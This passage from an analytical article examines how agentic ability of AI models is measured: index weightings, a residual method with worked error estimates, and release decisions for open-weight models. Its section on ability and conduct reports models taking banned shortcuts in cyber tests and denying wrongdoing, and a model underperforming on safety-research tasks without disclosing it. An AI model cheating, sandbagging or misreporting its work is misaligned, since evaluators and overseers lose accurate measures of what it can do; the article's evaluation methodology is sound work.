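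The index's category names don't show this change. The "Agents" category had 34% of the weight in June and 30% in September, and in October it became "Knowledge Work", with 25%. But the coding and science categories also contain agentic tasks, so the total agentic share changed differently. The table shows that share, calculated from Artificial Analysis's published weights, and the overall score of a hypothetical model that scores 40 on agentic tasks and 60 on everything else.

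| Version of the index | Introduced | Agentic share | Invented model's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | June 2026 | 50% | 50 |
| 4.3 | September 2026 | 40% | 52 |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | 60% | 48 |

The invented model's total changes by up to four points even though the model stays the same. In practice the tests changed too, so totals from different versions are even harder to compare.

A total that is 60% agentic suits a buyer who wants one number for choosing an agent. It is a poor baseline for finding out whether agentic ability is separate, because it already contains much of what the analyst wants to predict. If agentic tasks have a share w of the weight, then:

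agentic score − total = (1 − w) × (agentic score − score on everything else)

When agentic tasks make up 60% of the total score (w = 0.6), a model that scores 10 points lower on them than on everything else has an agentic score only 4 points below its total.

Category scores show differences that an overall score does not. Raschka lists Mistral Large 4 with an overall score of 26.0, and category scores of 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions. Knowledge work and coding are both mostly agentic, yet the model's knowledge work score is more than twice its coding score. The tests differ in difficulty, so the raw scores don't prove that the model is better at knowledge work than at coding. Testing that would require comparing each score with those of other models of similar general capability.

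The indices for professions are more relevant to a particular buyer. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* gives the components labelled agentic 30% of the weight in law, engineering and economics, 40% in finance and healthcare, and 65% in strategy and operations. But all six indices take their office work from the same benchmark of 91 tasks in four scenarios, so a model that does well in all six has not necessarily shown that its agentic ability carries over between professions.

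### Measuring the residual

No public index reports how far a model's agentic score departs from what its non-agentic scores predict, with a margin of error. An evaluator could measure this in five steps:

1. Choose held-out agentic tasks from several fields, such as software, office work, web research and science, and give the fields equal weight. Divide the tasks into two sets before testing any model, with different fields in each set if possible.
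2. Run every model several times on each task in the first set, both in one common harness and in the harness its developer recommends.
3. Predict each model's agentic score from non-agentic tests alone. Fit the formula to other developers' models, so that a close relative can't make the prediction look better than it is. Fit it separately for the two kinds of harness.
4. Subtract the predicted score from the observed one, and report the residual with its uncertainty.
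5. Repeat the comparison on the second set of tasks.

The non-agentic tests should be held-out too. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that open-weight developers optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than others. If a developer has trained a model for public question tests, its question scores will be too high, and so will the agentic score predicted from them. The model would then score lower than predicted on held-out agentic tasks, even if it were no worse at acting than at answering unfamiliar questions. This is a real danger because *How far behind are open models* found open-weight models almost twice as far behind on private benchmarks as on public ones.

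Suppose a model scores 150 on an index built like Epoch AI's but from held-out questions only. The agentic test has a difficulty of 148 and a slope of 0.1, so the predicted score is σ(0.1 × 2), or 55%. The model actually completes 43% of the tasks. The prediction has a standard error of 5 points and the observed score has one of 4 points. If the two errors are independent:

residual = 43 − 55 = −12 points

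combined error = √(5² + 4²) ≈ 6.4 points

The 95% interval for the residual runs from about −24.5 to +0.5. This suggests an agentic weakness, but a model without one would have a residual at least this large, in either direction, about 6% of the time. An evaluator who tested 20 such models should expect to find about one residual of this size by chance.

The residual can also be expressed in index points. The formula predicts a score of 43% for a model at 145.2, so this model performs like one 4.8 points less capable. Epoch AI found that a gap of 8 points corresponded to a lag of about four months, so the shortfall would correspond to a little over two months.

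Quadrupling the number of tasks would reduce the combined error only from 6.4 to 5.4 points. An error of 4 points is typical of about 150 independent tasks, and 600 tasks would halve it, but the prediction's error would stay at 5 points. That figure is realistic because PACE missed by 3.8 points on average, which corresponds to a standard error of nearly 5 if the misses follow a normal distribution.

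Suppose the second set of tasks gives a residual of −10, with errors of the same size, so that the average is −11. If the errors are independent, the error in the average falls to 4.5 points and the 95% interval runs from about −20 to −2, so the weakness is probably real. But if the evaluator uses the same question scores and reference models for both predictions, a mistake in the first may recur in the second. In the worst case, the error in the average is 5.7 points and the interval still just includes zero. The second comparison should therefore use new questions as well as new agentic tasks.

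The evaluator also needs to be clear about what the prediction error includes. If it is estimated from how far other models' scores fall from their predicted scores, some of it reflects those models' real agentic strengths and weaknesses. Comparing a model's shortfall with that error then shows whether the model is unusual. A shortfall of 12 points could be real and matter to a buyer without being unusual.

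Epoch AI's method estimates a single capability for each model, so it can't separate a model's real specialities from luck. It estimates the scatter of scores around their expected values separately for each benchmark, and this scatter shrinks as expected scores approach 0% or 100%. For example, a benchmark with a scatter of 10 points at an expected score of 50% has a scatter of 6 points at 90%. Repeated runs would show how much of the scatter is luck.

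If the residual is −12 in the common harness but close to zero in the developer's own, the cause is probably a poor match between the model and the common harness. A buyer who will use the developer's harness can ignore the −12. If the residual stays at −12 in both harnesses and in new fields, a separate agentic weakness is the better explanation.

### When a prediction is enough

Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and often want to know which are worth testing further. A prediction of agentic ability that takes little compute is good enough for this. The checkpoints share a design and most of their training data, so the prediction is likely to be off by a similar amount for each, which leaves their ranking unchanged. Mistakes also do little harm, because the developer can run the real agentic tasks on the few checkpoints predicted to do best before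 choosing one.

PACE put 84% of model pairs in the right order. At that rate, a ranking of ten checkpoints would have about seven of its 45 pairs in the wrong order, which is good enough for discarding the worst half but not for picking the best. PACE's models came from several developers, and checkpoints from one training run may be closer in ability and so harder to rank.

The prediction is also less useful once agentic training begins, because that training can improve a model's agentic scores while hardly changing its question scores. A developer who followed only question scores during that stage could miss most of the improvement. BenchPress can estimate a missing benchmark score for a general comparison, but it relies on patterns among existing models, so its estimate may be wrong for a model trained in a new way.

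Unusual models need direct tests for the same reason, including those that specialise in one field, have a new design or come from a developer with no other models in the data. The formula was fitted without similar models, so its usual error is a poor guide to how far off its predictions for them might be.

A prediction is also inadequate when a decision depends on a threshold. Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards for any model that can complete 60% of a set of dangerous cyber tasks. If the predicted score is 55% with a standard error of 5 points, there is about a one in six chance that the model is above the threshold. A developer choosing a checkpoint might accept that risk, but a regulator probably shouldn't accept it for a dangerous capability when a direct test could reduce it.

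The case for testing agentic ability directly is strongest when a developer is deciding whether to release a model's weights. Once the weights are released, users can remove the safeguards, copy the model and run it where nobody can monitor it. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* quotes AISI calling this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A developer can restrict a proprietary model after discovering that it is a more capable agent than expected, but can't recall copies of an open-weight model.

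A model whose agentic ability exceeds what its general capability predicts is therefore more dangerous here than one that falls short. Developers should test the model with its safeguards off and in the best harness available. Users may later build a better one, so tests in a weak harness could make the model look safer than it will be.

Direct tests also help governments judge how long they have to prepare. AISI, which has tracked cyber capabilities since 2023, found that open-weight models were six to ten months behind proprietary ones for most of 2025 and four to seven months behind by July 2026. Defenders who want to fix weaknesses before attackers can run a capable model privately need to know the cyber lag specifically, because the general lag may be longer or shorter.

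### Ability and conduct

An agentic score depends on what a model can do and how it behaves during the test. A model that breaks the rules, gives up early or deliberately does poor work can get a score that misrepresents its ability. This is less of a problem in question-answering tests because the model has fewer ways to behave badly.

Some testers deliberately include conduct in the score. Artificial Analysis does this in AutomationBench-AA, a set of 657 private office tasks that forms part of the Intelligence Index. A model's score on each task is the percentage of objectives it completes, or zero if it breaks any of the task's guardrails. Suppose one model completes 70% of objectives and breaks a guardrail in 5% of tasks, while another completes 80% and breaks one in 20%. If the breaches are unrelated to how much of each task the models complete, the first scores 66.5% and the second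 64%. That ranking makes sense for a company that needs a careful agent, but someone assessing a dangerous capability would want to know that the second model can do more.

Cheating has the opposite effect if a tester doesn't detect it. AISI counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope of a test or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. AISI uses an automated monitor to find such cases in the model's reasoning and actions, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models in AISI's cyber tests took banned shortcuts. When the models were asked afterwards whether they had cheated, fewer than half of their answers acknowledged that it was wrong, so asking them can't replace reading the records.

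A model can also get an inflated score without breaking an explicit rule. NIST describes "solution contamination", in which an agent solves a task with information it would not have in the real situation the test imitates. For example, an agent with internet access might find the published fix for the bug it is supposed to repair. This shows some skill at searching, but the test was meant to measure skill at repairing bugs.

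The security company Gray Swan launched a tracker in December 2026 that showed very large differences in how often models cheat. Such differences can distort a ranking. If two models each complete 40% of tasks honestly, and one passes another 10% by cheating, that model will look 10 points better as an agent. Gray Swan's rates come from its own scenarios, though, so an evaluator can't simply subtract them from scores on another benchmark.

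A model that deliberately does poor work looks less able than it is. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse on coding tasks presented as safety research than on similar tasks presented as capabilities research, and that the model did not disclose this. An earlier OpenAI model showed almost no such difference. The newer model could therefore seem to have lost ability on a benchmark made up of safety research. Presenting similar tasks in both ways, as OpenAI did, can expose the problem. Everitt and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness provides another check by comparing what a model achieves with what its separate skills should allow.

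An evaluator can separate ability from conduct by recording whether each run succeeded within the rules, succeeded by breaking them, or failed, and by noting refusals and abandoned tasks. The evaluator shouldn't just leave out runs with cheating, because models may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest. It is better to report two scores, one counting those runs as failures and the other counting them as successes.

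In the earlier example, suppose the observed 43% includes only honest successes, and the model reached the goal by cheating in another 8% of runs. Counting those runs as successes raises the score to 51% and shrinks the residual from −12 to −4. The score the model could have achieved honestly is probably between 43% and 51%, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 has separate sections on overall capabilities, cyber capabilities, agent security and safeguards. Readers can therefore judge how dangerous the model might be separately from how well its safeguards work.

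### One number or several

Many people will still prefer a single number because it is easy to remember and most differences between models are differences in general capability. Interconnects argues that one metric hides too many weaknesses and margins of error, but accepts that such metrics will always inform policy and help people follow broad trends.

A new agentic index would also give developers another benchmark to train for. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which someone designs a benchmark to separate current models, developers improve on it until it no longer separates them, and everyone moves on to another. An agentic index that starts as a good measure of a separate ability could end up measuring how hard each developer has trained for it.

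A single general index has the same problem, however, because developers can also train for the tests behind it. Artificial Analysis dropped IFBench from its index in June because the test no longer separated the leading models, and it has replaced several other tests since.

Training for an index can still be useful if the developer trains on a wide range of agentic tasks and the model becomes a better agent everywhere. The second set of private tasks can test for this. Suppose a model's residual on the public tasks rises from zero to +10 points. If it also rises to +8 on private tasks in other fields, the model has become a better agent, but if it stays at zero there, the developer has mostly trained for the index.

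Private tasks therefore need to make up a substantial part of any agentic index. Artificial Analysis raised the weight of evaluations with private tasks or answers in its general index from 40% to 45% in September, partly to make the index harder to game, according to an announcement archived by The Code.

Replacing tasks often would also make an index harder to train for, but it can make old and new scores impossible to compare. Globaia, a website that charts AI progress since 2023, stopped using the Intelligence Index in November 2026 because version 5 included new scores for only the newest models. It switched to Epoch AI's index, which can put old and new models on one scale if enough models have been run on overlapping sets of tests. An agentic index could do the same if testers ran some models on both the old and new tasks whenever they replaced tasks.

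A separate measure can supplement the single number instead of replacing it. A tester could publish the general score for every model and add the agentic residual only when it is clearly larger than its error and has been replicated on a second set of tasks. Most readers would still see one number, with a warning for the models where it is misleading.
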